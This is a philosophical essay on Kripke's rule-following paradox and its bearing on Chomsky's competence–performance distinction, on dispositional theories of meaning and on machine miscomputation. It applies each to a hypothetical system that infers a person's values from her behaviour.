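Kripke himself pointed out in two footnotes that his argument affects the notion of competence. *Chomsky and Wittgenstein on Linguistic Competence* (McNally and McNally, 2012) discusses these footnotes at length. Competence consists of having rules, so appealing to it cannot explain what following a rule is. Kripke adds that on the view he finds in Wittgenstein, saying that someone follows a rule neither states a fact nor explains behavior. If that is right, he says, linguists' use of the notion of competence "needs serious reconsideration", though it may not be meaningless. Linguists face the problem of error too, since they cannot set performance errors aside until they know which rules the speaker has. Kripke also thinks Wittgenstein would have liked Chomsky's idea that children extend a small sample of sentences in the same way simply because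 that is how members of our species do it.

Chomsky devoted a chapter of *Knowledge of Language* (1986) to the challenge and called it the most interesting general critique of his program. He replied, in part, that a claim about someone's rules is an ordinary scientific hypothesis. Scholz's *'Kriptenstein's' Skeptical Paradox and Chomsky's Reply* quotes his comparison with chemistry, in which statements about a speaker's rules are true or false in much the same way as statements about the structure of benzene. The rules belong to a state of the speaker's mind. Even if two grammars generate the same sentences, it could be a fact that the speaker uses one and not the other.

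The philosopher W. V. Quine had already doubted that there are such facts. Cain (2005), in *Confronting Philosophical Objections to Chomskyan Linguistics*, retells Quine's example of two groups of Danish children who learn English from different grammar books. The books give different rules that permit the same sentences, and each group consults its own book while constructing sentences, so the two groups follow different rules. But people who grow up speaking English don't consult a book, and Quine saw no fact that could make one set of rules theirs if another fits their behavior and dispositions equally well.

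Ludlow (2011), in *The Philosophy of Generative Linguistics*, reports Chomsky's answer to Quine that scientists always have to choose between theories that fit the data. A linguist can also ask which grammar best explains how children learn the language, how people process sentences and what they lose after brain damage. This is right as a point about method, and it shows that linguists have more to go on than lists of sentences. But Cain objects that it misses Quine's argument, which was that there is no fact about which rules people have, not that we lack conclusive evidence about them.

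Cain also thinks Chomsky never directly confronts Kripke's argument, because most of Chomsky's chapter concerns the solution Kripke draws from Wittgenstein, which gives the community a large part. Against that solution, Chomsky points out that we readily attribute rules to people whose responses differ from ours, such as speakers of a dialect who say "I want for to do it myself". This is a fair point, but even if it refutes the solution, it doesn't answer the skeptic's question about Ana.

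### Having a rule and being able to use it

Chomsky separately argues that knowing a language is not the same as being able to use it. In his example, as Tsohatzidis describes it, an English-speaking woman suffers a brain injury that leaves her language areas intact but prevents her from using them, even in thought. When the effects wear off, she speaks English again without relearning it. Chomsky says that she knew English all along, although for a while she could not speak or understand it.

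The philosopher Anthony Kenny replied that she also kept the ability to speak English and lost only the power to exercise it. Chomsky dismissed this as a new sense of "ability" invented to save a theory. Tsohatzidis defends Kenny with a simpler example. An orchestral conductor cannot conduct while asleep, but nobody thinks the skill disappears every night. Kenny's distinction seems ordinary, and Chomsky is in a weak position to reject it, since his own distinction between competence and performance also requires that people can have something they temporarily cannot use.

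Tsohatzidis then describes a child who suffers such an injury a few weeks after birth and dies at ten, never having used any language. The child clearly never knew English, and Tsohatzidis concludes that we cannot make sense of linguistic knowledge without some reference to behavior. Chomsky could answer that the child never learned English, so the example does not show that acquired knowledge consists in behavior. Neither side denies that a person can keep a rule through a period when it has no effect. So it makes sense to say that Ana still has rule K at nine on Thursday evening, just as the conductor still has the skill at three in the morning, but this does not settle whether K is the rule she has.

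### Looking for the rule inside the speaker

McNally and McNally put the skeptic's question in terms of Chomsky's later theory, which holds that children are born with general principles of grammar that leave some settings open, and that they fix these settings from the speech they hear. One setting decides whether a verb comes before its object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese. A man whose English has always been normal might one day say "I the book to John gave" and insist that he is speaking as he always has. His setting may always have been "verb first, except when talking about books", and he may never have talked about a book before. McNally and McNally argue that Chomsky cannot rule this out, because any evidence for the normal setting fits the deviant one as well.

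That would be true if the evidence consisted only of the man's earlier sentences. Cain suggests also looking at how the sentences come about. On his account, the part of the brain responsible for language has a rule only if its output fits the rule and the same underlying process is at work whenever it does. If one process puts verbs before their objects, whatever the topic, then the man had the general rule. A rule with an exception for books would need a mechanism in him that responds to books and reverses the order. Even if his sentences had never revealed such a mechanism, its presence or absence would be a fact about him.

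This is probably the best available defense of Chomsky's claim that one grammar, rather than its rival, can be the speaker's own. But it requires a lot from neuroscience, and linguists have had trouble connecting grammars with processes even in simple cases. Scholz describes an early theory that listeners work backward through the steps by which the grammar derives a sentence, taking the same time for each. In the grammar of *Aspects*, passive sentences need one more step than active ones, so listeners should take longer to process them. Some early results fitted this prediction, but later experiments found no correlation between the number of steps and the time people take.

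The psychologists Fodor, Bever and Garrett responded by keeping the grammar and supposing that listeners use shortcuts. Scholz objects that if any shortcut is allowed, almost any mechanism will count as using almost any grammar, so it means little to say that a speaker uses a particular one. Berwick and Weinberg later proposed a stricter link, a simple translation between the structures that the grammar assigns and those that the mechanism finds. But many different mechanisms can satisfy this condition for a single grammar. These results do not refute Cain's account, which does not require each step to take a fixed time. They do suggest that an observer cannot identify the rule from the process without a theory of how the two are related.

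Chomsky later gave Kripke a different answer. According to Ludlow, he conceded that there may be no fact about which program a computer runs, apart from what its designer intended, but held that the human capacity for language is a natural object, like the genome, and has a definite structure whatever anyone intends. Ludlow doubts that the difference between natural and artificial things can matter so much. If we learned that Martians had designed our capacity for language and implanted it in our ancestors, it would be odd to conclude that English speakers had no definite grammar.

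Ludlow prefers to point out that the skeptic's question arises for other sciences too. Mineralogists explain a crystal's shape by its underlying structure, and a skeptic could propose other structures that fit every observation so far. Nobody thinks mineralogy must stop until someone answers the skeptic. This defends linguistics well against the charge that it is uniquely suspect, but it helps less with errors, because a misshapen crystal has not made a mistake. An extractor needs to know both Ana's rule and which parts of her conduct depart from it.

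Ludlow also reports an argument by the philosopher Scott Soames that Kripke's skeptic confuses two questions. One is whether the physical and behavioral facts fix what a person means, so that no one could share all those facts and mean something else. The other is whether anyone could work out what the person means from those facts alone. Soames is confident that the facts fix the meaning, but he does not know how to derive it from them and suspects that nobody can. If he is right, there may well be a fact about whether Ana has K or T, and it need not be anything mysterious beyond the physical and behavioral facts. An extractor would still have no known way to find it, because it would have to do the derivation that Soames suspects is impossible.

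### Rules without an "ought"

The other main part of Chomsky's reply concerns normativity. He says that the language rules of a speaker, Jones, "entail nothing about what Jones ought to do" (quoted in McNally and McNally). Jones might have good reason not to observe them on some occasion, and they would still be his rules. When a child says "sleeped", adults call it incorrect, but Chomsky thinks this only means that the child's rules differ from the adults'. We would not say that an Irish adult who says "There himself goes down the road" has incorrect rules.

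Scholz thinks Chomsky cannot give this answer and keep his distinction between competence and performance. She agrees that a linguist's description does not tell anyone how to speak. An anthropologist can likewise describe a community's moral code without telling anyone to follow it, but the code still permits some conduct and forbids other conduct. In the same way, a child's rules make some of the child's utterances correct and others incorrect. If the child's rule for the past tense is to add "-ed" to every verb, then "sleeped" is correct by that rule, whatever adults say, and "sleep," said in a hurry, is a slip. Scholz argues that without some such standard, no utterance could count as a performance error.

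Chomsky can meet much of this objection because he can define a slip without implying that the child ought to have matched the rules. A slip can be an utterance that does not match what the rules generate because something else, such as haste, affected the result. Scholz herself notes that Chomsky once drew the distinction in roughly this way, as an idealization that leaves out interfering factors.

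Cain defends the same position by asking where the "ought" in other rules comes from. Children learn chess from people who state the rules, correct illegal moves and expect an apology for cheating. These practices, and the regret or shame players come to feel, may explain why it is wrong to move a rook diagonally. Nobody teaches a toddler that verbs come before their objects, so this rule could govern the toddler's speech without any "ought".

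McNally and McNally object that if speakers are judged only by their own rules, and anything they say fits some deviant rule, then nothing they say can be incorrect. But on Chomsky's view, the state of a speaker's mind, not their latest utterance, decides which rule they have, so an utterance can fail to match the rule. The objection therefore succeeds only if there is no such state, which is what the earlier dispute was about. McNally and McNally themselves say it would be too hasty to conclude that Chomsky's project has failed.

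The thin standard may be enough for grammar, but it is not enough for values. Suppose that, according to a competence theory of Ana, the mechanism behind her promises makes the phone call when left undisturbed. We would still have to add that the undisturbed mechanism does what she cares about, and this is not always true of people. When a smoker who wants to quit is rested and alert, he is better at finding his lighter and remembers to buy a new pack before the shop closes, so his smoking is not a lapse in attention. Competence in Chomsky's sense would include his habit, and we could not learn from the competence–performance distinction that he wishes he did not have it.

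### What makes a factor irrelevant?

Chomsky calls memory, distraction and similar conditions "grammatically irrelevant", which assumes that we already know the grammar. Without knowing it, we could not say whether a given condition is part of the rules or interferes with following them. Ludlow finds the same circularity in Kripke's remarks about machines. We cannot tell what program a system is running without knowing whether it is working properly, which we cannot tell without knowing the program.

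Linguists escape the circle by starting with the easy cases. Chomsky says that any proposed test of grammaticalness must agree with native speakers in a mass of clear cases before anyone relies on it in unclear ones. Linguists then propose a grammar together with a list of interfering factors and revise both as they learn more. Evidence unrelated to the grammar can support these factors, so the choice of them is not arbitrary. For example, limited memory makes it hard to remember a long shopping list and to follow nested clauses, and pencil and paper help with both. Similarly, the old lamp's trouble in the cold would be easier to classify if all its metal parts stiffened in winter.

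An extractor could treat tiredness the same way, by checking whether Ana also burns the rice, misreads her bank statement and leaves her keys in the door on evenings when she breaks promises. If she does, tiredness affects her generally, as memory limits affect readers. If she skips the call but plays online chess well until midnight, tiredness is a poor explanation, and the extractor should consider whether she wanted to make the call.

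Even good evidence of a general effect would not show that Ana's rule ignores tiredness. A rule for relative clauses need not refer to memory, but a sensible rule about promises might well make an exception for exhaustion, as most people's rules do for illness. If Ana had decided that small promises lapse when she is worn out, she would still burn the rice when tired. Chomsky's list also includes shifts of interest, which a linguist can safely ignore because losing interest halfway through a sentence does not change the grammar of English. But if Ana loses interest in talking to her friend by nine o'clock, that may interfere with what she values, or it may be part of what the extractor is trying to find out.

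## Can idealized dispositions pick out the rule a person follows?

Chomsky could set tiredness aside because he was describing an ideal speaker. A philosopher who thinks that dispositions fix meaning can idealize similarly. The simple dispositional theory counts whatever Smith would say as correct, so it makes 28 the right answer to his 19 + 19. A better theory might count only what he would say in good conditions or settle on after checking his work, or it might weigh all his dispositions against one another. If one of these theories can tell Smith's mistakes from his rule without assuming the rule in advance, it might do the same for what Ana does in the evenings.

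### Sums too long for a lifetime

Before it can deal with mistakes, the theory needs enough dispositions to cover addition. Blackburn replied to the finitude problem by comparing a person's dispositions with a glass's fragility. Someone could strike a fragile glass at any of infinitely many places and times. It would break if struck near Alpha Centauri, although no ordinary glass would survive the journey. Similarly, Blackburn thinks we can talk about what Ana would answer if she could exercise the dispositions she has with ordinary numbers on enormous ones. She would reach that answer by repeating procedures she is already disposed to use.

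The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that using a procedure is already following a rule, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. In *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, Boghossian (2015) rejects the comparison with the glass. The glass would still be the same glass if it were moved to Alpha Centauri. But Ana might need a brain the size of the universe to add what Boghossian calls inaccessible numbers, those too long for her to take in, and that would no longer be a human brain. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would conclude that she has the potential to be world champion with the brain she has now.

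Jared Warren (2020), in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster*, tries to pick out the rule using only dispositions that Ana's actual brain has. ("Kripkenstein" is the philosophers' nickname for Wittgenstein as Kripke presents him.) Any long sum consists of short steps. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, gives the example of someone so slow that he would die before finishing 714,231,723,055,439 + 231,135,230,349,825. He is still disposed to carry out each step, such as adding 9 and 5, writing the 4 and carrying the 1. Warren calls this a composite disposition.

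Jackman also relies on dispositions that people already have. If Ana were asked to add 1 to a number ending in 7, she would change the 7 to an 8 without checking how many digits come before it. If someone showed her two numerals too long to see in full, with 5 written as their sum, she would say there was a mistake. Both dispositions count against her following a quus rule that differs from plus only for sums too large for her to work out. Jackman admits that some rivals to plus are harder to exclude, such as a function that gets one digit wrong in one of those sums.

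Guardo argues that being able to do the long sum differs from having the composite disposition as buying a house differs from buying the bricks. Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, instead accepts that nobody could follow the rule for addition with a numeral that, in ten-point type, ran the length of the Great Wall of China. But Yamada holds that people can still understand the rule, because understanding a rule does not require being able to follow it in every instance.

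For sums, a person's dispositions to carry out the simple steps are probably enough to pick out the rule, because the column method also fixes how the steps combine. Choices too large for Ana to think through are harder. She may have a disposition about how a policy should treat any one person but none about how to combine eight billion such judgments, such as whether many small losses outweigh one large one.

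### Answers in good conditions

The natural way to deal with mistakes is to count only the answers a person would give in ideal conditions, but this requires stating what those conditions are. Kripke objects that we are confident Ana would give the sum in ideal conditions only because we assume that she means addition. If she meant quus, she would answer 5 in ideal conditions.

Guardo considers two ways of stating the conditions without this assumption, and both fail. If ideal conditions include a longer life and extra brain tissue, Ana might add perfectly, but the disposition would not be one she has now, just as a diamond cup is not fragile merely because it would break if someone rebuilt it as ordinary glass. If they include only a longer life and unlimited writing materials, her brain is unchanged, but some people have incorrigible tendencies to make mistakes, even with more time and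 paper. If Smith never learned to carry, he will still write 28 under these conditions.

Yamada points out that a dispositional theory can allow for some errors without listing good conditions. Someone who follows the rule "take a pill every six hours" may take one every five because her watch runs fast. She is disposed to take a pill whenever it seems to her that six hours have passed, and she can have this disposition even when they have not. This explains a common kind of error, in which a person acts properly on a false belief, though Yamada does not regard it as a complete theory. This account does not help with Smith, who sees the numbers correctly and still writes 28.

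The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed another way to separate right uses of a word from wrong ones. Like other theorists Boghossian discusses, he wanted to explain meaning without using the notion of meaning. Suppose a man sees a cow on a dark night and says "horse". On Fodor's theory, this use depends on the man's use of "horse" for horses. If horses did not prompt him to say it, cows in the dark wouldn't either. The reverse does not hold, because he could stop confusing cows with horses and still call horses "horses". Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. He held that "horse" means horse because the word's other uses depend in this way on its use for horses.

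The main objection is that the dependence seems to hold because of what the word means. The man says "horse" in the dark because he takes the cow for a horse, and "horse" is his word for horses. Without this explanation, it is unclear why the dependence must run in one direction. We can imagine an injury that leaves him unable to recognize horses by day but still prone to say "horse" at dim shapes at night. To dismiss that case as irrelevant, we would need a reason that does not appeal to what he means.

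Sums raise a further difficulty for Fodor's theory, which requires a mistake to depend on correct answers and not the other way around. Smith doesn't carry, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19. If a teacher showed him how to carry, that answer would change but his answer to 23 + 45 would not. If he forgot how to add columns, he would lose both. So 28 seems to depend on his correct answers in the way the theory requires. But some spies who enciphered messages by hand added digits without carrying, because their system called for it. If a spy's pupil had learned only this method, the same lesson in carrying would have the same effect on his answers. The pattern of dependence is the same for both, yet the pupil's 28 is correct by his rule, while Smith's, we want to say, is a mistake.

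### Normal and stable

Warren's theory is the most detailed recent attempt to specify good conditions without mentioning the rule. According to Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, it and most other recent theories of this kind concern the content of thoughts rather than the meaning of words, partly because a disposition does not guide a speaker or give her a reason for what she says. This suits an extractor, which observes Ana from outside. Warren uses three terms:

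- A situation is **normal** if nothing inside or outside the person is interfering with their general cognitive functioning. The person is not drunk, exhausted or badly hungover, and the air contains no mind-bending chemicals.
- A disposition is **general** if the person acts on it in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant class.
- An answer is **stable** if, as the person makes more independent attempts at the problem, the ratio of other answers to that answer tends toward zero.

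On this theory, Ana means addition by "+" if she has a general disposition to stably give the sum in normal situations. If she forgets to carry the 1 in the seventeenth step of a long calculation, Warren counts this as a mistake because she would stably carry it at that step in normal situations. His definitions do not mention addition or any other rule Ana might be following. People would answer differently without alcohol or without oxygen, so Warren also has to explain why alcohol interferes with thinking and oxygen does not. He appeals to the conditions in which human cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed, which brings in the notion of biological function.

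The theory deals well with slips, but not with Smith's error if he never learned to carry. Even when he is rested and sober, he answers 28 every time he tries the sum, so Warren's definitions, like the simple theory, make 28 correct.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes a more general objection. Ana's stable disposition to answer 125 is compatible with her meaning addition and answering correctly, but also with her meaning some function like quus and answering incorrectly every time. To rule out the second possibility, the normal conditions would have to guarantee that she means none of the infinitely many functions that differ from addition. According to the entry, it is hard to see how any conditions could do this unless one of them was that she means addition, which would make the theory circular.

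Warren can reasonably reply that if meaning addition just is having this disposition, nobody can have the disposition and mean something else. But then the theory depends on the claim that meaning is this disposition and no other, and Guardo argues that nothing justifies that claim. Ana is disposed to answer 125 when she is clear-headed, and she may also be disposed to answer 115 when she is worn out. If so, she has both dispositions today. Warren cannot justify choosing the clear-headed one by saying that it gives the right answer, since the theory is supposed to explain what makes an answer right.

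Scientists in other fields do justify claims of this sort. Neuroscientists who say that the brain stores general knowledge in the neocortex, its outer layer, can cite brain scans and patients with damage there. Guardo thinks that defenders of dispositions have no comparable evidence. In his view, Warren has shown at most that if clear-headed answers fix meaning, then people mostly mean what we think they mean. This gives the theory some support, since a theory that got ordinary words wrong would be hopeless. But it is weak support for an extractor, because we don't already know what Ana values, the way we know that people mean addition by "+".

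Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, doubts that stability excludes even quite odd rivals to addition. He imagines a rule called temporal quadding, which requires the quum on every prime-numbered attempt (the second, third, fifth and so on) and the sum on the others. Suppose Ana always answers 125. Her answers break this rule on the prime attempts, which are 168 of the first 1,000 but only 78,498 of the first million. The proportion keeps falling toward zero, so by this measure she follows temporal quadding about as stably as she follows addition. Warren could reply that stability means repeating the same answer, which temporal quadding does not require. That seems fair, although the skeptic will ask why a rule has to give the same answer every time.

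Berg's other objection concerns mistakes that people make in good conditions. Warren admits that there are some, because a few interfering factors may have "slipped through the net". Berg asks what makes them mistakes if a person's dispositions in those same conditions set the standard. Warren can answer that a rare mistake conflicts with what the person does in most normal situations, but this answer fails for regular mistakes. Someone who cannot tell elms from beeches may call both "elm" even in good conditions, while insisting that they are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them. On Warren's theory, this person's "elm" covers beeches too, so calling a beech an elm is not a mistake.

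*A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* proposes giving up standards of correctness altogether. On this view, communication requires only that speakers' dispositions agree, and a speaker alone needs only stable dispositions. An extractor built on this view could describe Ana's habits in full, but none of them would count as errors to remove.

### Taking an answer back

The person who calls beeches "elm" would probably take it back if a botanist pointed out the difference. On Jackman's theory, this can count as evidence, because the theory starts from all of a person's dispositions, including those to withdraw what they have said. One way he suggests to make this precise is to imagine that a speaker becomes aware of every conflict among the sentences she holds true and revises them until none remain. Her words mean whatever would make the surviving sentences true. A belief is central if she would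 keep it when it conflicted with others. Jackman calls this principle Peircian Charity, after the philosopher Charles Peirce, who linked truth to the opinion that inquiry would finally settle on.

This distinguishes Smith from the spy's pupil, which asymmetric dependence could not do. Smith would retract his answer of 28 after counting two heaps of 19 marbles each and getting 38. The pupil would also count 38, but he would see nothing to correct because he never used "+" to talk about heaps.

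Berg thinks this sort of reply gives up the theory. If the elm-namer defers to botanists, something outside the speaker sets the standard, and someone still has to explain what makes the botanists' use correct. This is less of a problem when the outside thing is a heap of marbles, because Smith himself treats the count as deciding the matter. Even with botanists, the disposition to defer is the speaker's own, but what the speaker would say after meeting a botanist depends on which botanist it is.

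### Rested Ana and tired Ana

Warren's theory doesn't determine whether Ana follows K (keep promises) or T (keep promises unless tired). The two rules differ only on evenings when she is tired, and the theory excludes those evenings as abnormal because Warren lists exhaustion as an interfering factor.

Setting aside Ana's tiredness causes no difficulty with sums, because 68 + 57 is the same question whether or not she is tired, and her rested answer can correct her tired one. But a rule about keeping promises might mention tiredness. If she makes a call on a Saturday morning when she is rested, that is no evidence about whether she thinks she owes one at nine on a Thursday when she is exhausted.

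Philosophers have also tried to treat such factors as masks, which hide a disposition without removing it. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it won't break when dropped. Likewise, Ana might still be disposed to keep her promises when tiredness stops her from doing so. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that this cannot explain rule-following in general, because some of the interfering dispositions are fairly permanent and belong to the person. Foam is separate from the glass and can be removed, but Ana's tendency to give up when tired is as much a part of her as her tendency to call when rested, and she has had it for years.

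The strongest version of the theory must therefore rely on what Ana would judge about tired evenings once she had seen how her judgments conflict. Suppose someone describes last Thursday to her in detail when she is rested, and she says she should have called and would want a push next time. Her regret, her apologies and the alarms she sets on her phone all fit this. On Jackman's theory, the lapse is then a mistake, and K is her rule. Suppose instead that she says, "I told everyone those promises lapse when I'm worn out," and her friends confirm it. Then T is her rule, and the assistant should let her sleep. In either case, Ana's own dispositions determine whether tiredness is an interference, so the extractor does not have to decide.

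Ana's answers may conflict, however, if she wants the push at noon and refuses it at nine in the evening. At nine she may say that she always promises too much at noon because she forgets how she feels in the evening. Rested Ana adds better and remembers more, but only tired Ana currently knows how tired she is, and this is surely relevant to whether a small promise should give way. An extractor could try to reconcile the two by reminding noon Ana how the evening felt and nine o'clock Ana how her friend took the last missed call. If they then agree, the extractor has its answer.

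If Ana's rested and tired judgments disagree, someone must choose which to count. An extractor could favor the state she is in for more hours. She is tired on most weekday evenings and rested for most of the day, but nobody would think her values had changed if she started sleeping an hour less. The extractor could instead favor the judgment she holds more firmly, but people can hold judgments very firmly when they are tired. A designer who programs the extractor to favor rested judgments has made the choice for her and should say so. Alternatively, the extractor could report that Ana has no settled rule for evenings when she is tired, like the child who patches a half-learned method of subtraction in different ways.

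### When the corrections are biased

People's corrections often don't improve their answers, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do. If Smith checks 19 + 19 by working it in columns again, he gets 28 again and becomes more confident with each check. Counting marbles would help him, but only if he thinks of doing it.

False beliefs can also survive checking. Following Boghossian, Berg describes someone who mistakes a horse for a cow because they have the wrong idea of what cows look like. A second look in better light will only confirm the error. A defender of idealized dispositions could require that an answer also survive new information, such as a visit to a dairy farm. Berg replies that if the person's dispositions already make "cow" mean "cow or horse", the person has no reason to accept the correction. But Berg overlooks that being ready to accept the correction is also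 one of the person's dispositions. The defender still needs to specify which information counts, since being told about cows and being hypnotized would both change what the person says, but only the first should count. Berg notes that information counts only if it is relevant, and that judging relevance seems to require knowing what the person is thinking about.

With values, reflection itself can be biased. Suppose Ana grew up in a family that regarded rest as laziness. Whenever she thinks over a missed call, she concludes that she let her friend down, even if she was in bed with a fever. Her conclusion is stable, and more reflection strengthens it. Suppose Ines has evenings exactly like Ana's but always finds an excuse afterward and believes it. An extractor that relied on reflection would assign K to Ana and T to Ines. The two may have different values, or they may have the same values,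 with Ana prone to guilt and Ines to excuses.

The order of the corrections can also matter. Suppose Ana believes that people must keep their promises and that nobody who is exhausted owes anyone a phone call, and has never noticed the conflict. If she first discusses it with the friend she let down, she may give up the second belief. If she first discusses it with her doctor, she may give up the first. Either way, her beliefs end up consistent and she sees no reason to go back. Jackman's principle refers to the sentences that would survive revision as if there were only one such set, but in a case like this there may be two.

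Ana's other dispositions can sometimes expose a biased correction. She would never blame a friend who missed a call because of a fever, which conflicts with her verdict on herself. If someone pointed out the conflict, she might decide that she had been too hard on herself, or she might instead reply that she holds herself to a higher standard than other people. And if her upbringing has made her just as severe with her friends, none of her judgments will conflict with her guilt, however long she reflects.

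## What makes a state of a machine or an organ a malfunction?

Ana's judgments about her own lapses can be biased, so an extractor would do better with a standard of error that does not depend on them. Medicine seems to have such a standard, since a cardiologist can find that a heart is failing even if the patient feels well. A mechanic can likewise find a fault in an engine. If some states of Ana's brain are malfunctions in the same sense, an extractor could discount whatever they cause and read her values from the rest. But Kripke argued that physical facts alone do not determine when a machine is malfunctioning, even if the machine only does arithmetic.

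### A machine that fell from the sky

Kripke made the argument briefly in his book on Wittgenstein and at length in a lecture in Austria in August 1984. The Saul Kripke Center's *Archive* holds the lecture. His target was functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a program that many different machines could run. Burgess (2016) sets out the lecture from a transcript in *Kripke on Functionalism* and notes that Kripke speaks there for himself, not for Wittgenstein.

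Suppose a functionalist says that a brain multiplies by running a program that gives the product of any two numbers. Kripke observes that no device with a fixed amount of storage can run such a program. Such a device can add numbers of any length if it receives them one column at a time, because it only has to remember what to carry. To multiply, it would have to store intermediate results that grow with the numbers, and it would run out of storage when the numbers were large enough.

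The functionalist could answer that the brain is an imperfect copy of an ideal machine with unlimited storage. But every physical copy of an ideal machine sometimes goes wrong and eventually breaks down for good. Its outputs, like a person's dispositions, therefore also fit functions that differ from multiplication only for numbers too large for the copy to handle.

A machine malfunctions only as an implementation of a particular program, and the physical facts do not determine which program to judge it by. This is Kripke's answer to the claim that a calculator would always give the product if it didn't malfunction, and Burgess considers it the most important point in the lecture. To malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do. Physicists stopped talking about what things are supposed to do in the seventeenth century, when they gave up explaining falling stones by where the stones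 were trying to go. So "malfunctioning", unlike "hot", does not name a physical property.

Suppose an old mechanical adder gives 125 for 68 + 57 in summer. In winter its oil thickens, a gear fails to carry, and it gives 115. We would say that it adds and that the cold interferes. But its behavior also fits the rule "carry only above ten degrees", and by that rule it would be malfunctioning if it carried in the cold. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, argues similarly that a machine with a stuck gear or a melted component could be working perfectly relative to some eccentric program.

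Some readers of Feser's post objected that anyone who understands a computer can open it and see whether it adds. Opening Ana's adder would show how it will behave at any temperature. It would not show that the thick oil is a fault, because people also build things to stop working under certain conditions, such as the fuse one reader mentioned. An engineer who found the adder on another planet would have to guess what its makers intended. The engineer would probably guess correctly that they meant it to add, since it is hard to see why anyone would want a machine that stops carrying in the cold.

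We rarely notice the problem because we usually know who made a machine and why. It would be obvious with an object that, in Kripke's phrase, "just fell from the sky". A brain is more like that object, since no person designed it. Burgess adds that even a divine designer would not help unless we had been told by that designer which program the brain was meant to run.

Even having a designer might not settle what a person values. If Martians had built Ana to water plants, her neglect of her neighbor's plants would be a fault by their standards, but it would not follow that she had failed by her own.

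### Can working conditions be stated physically?

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that the usual definition of physical computation can escape Kripke's objection, without becoming circular, if we add a small and natural refinement to it.

One way to attempt this for the adder is to state its working conditions in physical terms, without mentioning addition. Someone keeps it between 10 and 40 degrees, replaces any wheel that loses a tooth, and attaches more wheels when the numbers get longer. Under these conditions it would give the sum of any two numbers. This approach resembles the good-conditions accounts of meaning, applied to a machine.

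Jeff Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) defends Kripke, arguing that any choice of working conditions runs into the circularity that Ludlow found in Kripke's remarks about machines, because how we idealize a machine's behavior depends on which function we think it computes. We choose 10 to 40 degrees as the working range for Ana's adder because it adds properly at those temperatures. Someone who believed that it was built to stop carrying in the cold would include winter temperatures too.

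In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018), Buechner extends the argument to ordinary computers. He pictures a path that branches at each stage of a machine's operation, since each stage can count as normal working or as breakdown. After ten stages, there are 1,024 ways to divide the machine's history into proper operation and error. He also asks which of a computer's users gets to stipulate its function, and what competence that user would need, but leaves both questions open.

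Stabler and Buechner can both be largely right. Once someone has specified the conditions, what the adder would do under them is a physical fact that can be stated without circularity. But nothing in the adder determines which conditions are the proper ones. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to describe the machine, because it is true both that it adds when warm and that it drops the carry when cold. An extractor, however, needs to know which of Ana's conditions are the proper ones, and describing her evenings accurately doesn't settle that.

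### One worn gate

Philosophers who study computers call the same problem "miscomputation", which roughly means computing wrongly. Gualtiero Piccinini thinks any adequate theory of computing must account for it. In *The Importance of Miscomputation*, he cites the faulty arithmetic unit that led Intel to recall its Pentium chip. He says that a theory on which computing is only mapping physical states to the states of an algorithm can do little to explain such errors, because some mapping will fit whatever the chip does.

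A single logic gate is enough to compare the theories. Suppose it has two inputs, each at 0 or 5 volts. It outputs 5 volts if their sum reaches a threshold, and 0 volts otherwise. The threshold is 7.5 volts when the gate is new, but years of heat lower it to 2.5 volts.

| Inputs | Output when new | Output when worn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 and 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 |

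If 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, the new gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. The worn gate computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. So the worn gate either computes AND badly or computes OR perfectly.

On Piccinini's own theory, a computer is a mechanism whose parts have the function of transforming signals according to a rule. A part with a function can fail to perform it, so the worn gate miscomputes. In *Physical Computation* (2015), he distinguishes five standards by which a system can go wrong. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, sets them out, and the gate could fall short of any of them:

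- The designer wanted an OR gate but drew an AND gate, so the gate does not do what the designer intended.
- The drawing was right, but the factory set the wrong threshold, so the gate does not match the blueprint.
- The factory built it correctly and the threshold later drifted, so the gate no longer works as built.
- A programmer wrote instructions that use the gate for the wrong job.
- A user fed it the wrong inputs.

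Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, sorted such cases into errors of functioning and errors of design, and attributed only the first kind to the system itself. On their view, the drifted threshold is an error of functioning, while a wrong drawing is the designer's mistake. Dewhurst, in *Mechanistic miscomputation* (2014), defined miscomputation more narrowly and argued that a physically sound machine cannot miscompute because of a programmer's error.

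By 2020 Dewhurst had concluded that even a gate that has drifted from AND to OR does not miscompute. A gate's structure determines how it responds to voltages, without the gate understanding a rule or choosing to obey it, and this gate's structure now embodies the rule for OR. Dewhurst accepts that the gate is a malfunctioning component, but denies that anything is wrong with its computing. This leaves open what makes it a malfunctioning component, and the only available answer seems to be that someone wanted an AND gate.

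Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, keeps the idea of miscomputation and explains it with two kinds of function. A gate's actual function is what it computes, which depends only on its physical structure. Its proper function is what it should compute, which depends on something outside it, such as its designer's intentions or a history of selection. A gate miscomputes when it computes something other than what it should, as the worn gate does when it computes OR instead of AND. A gate with no power does not miscompute, because it computes nothing. Tucker thinks it is hard to identify what a broken system actually computes on Piccinini's approach, and a theory of error needs to identify that as well as what the system should have done.

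Tucker and Dewhurst have little left to dispute, since Dewhurst allows that mismatches of this kind explain what people usually call miscomputation. Tucker's version is more useful for an extractor because it shows what is missing in Ana's case. Her brain may actually compute T (keep promises unless tired). She could still be supposed to compute K (keep promises), but an extractor can't tell this from her present structure, just as it can't tell from the worn gate's structure that the gate should compute AND.

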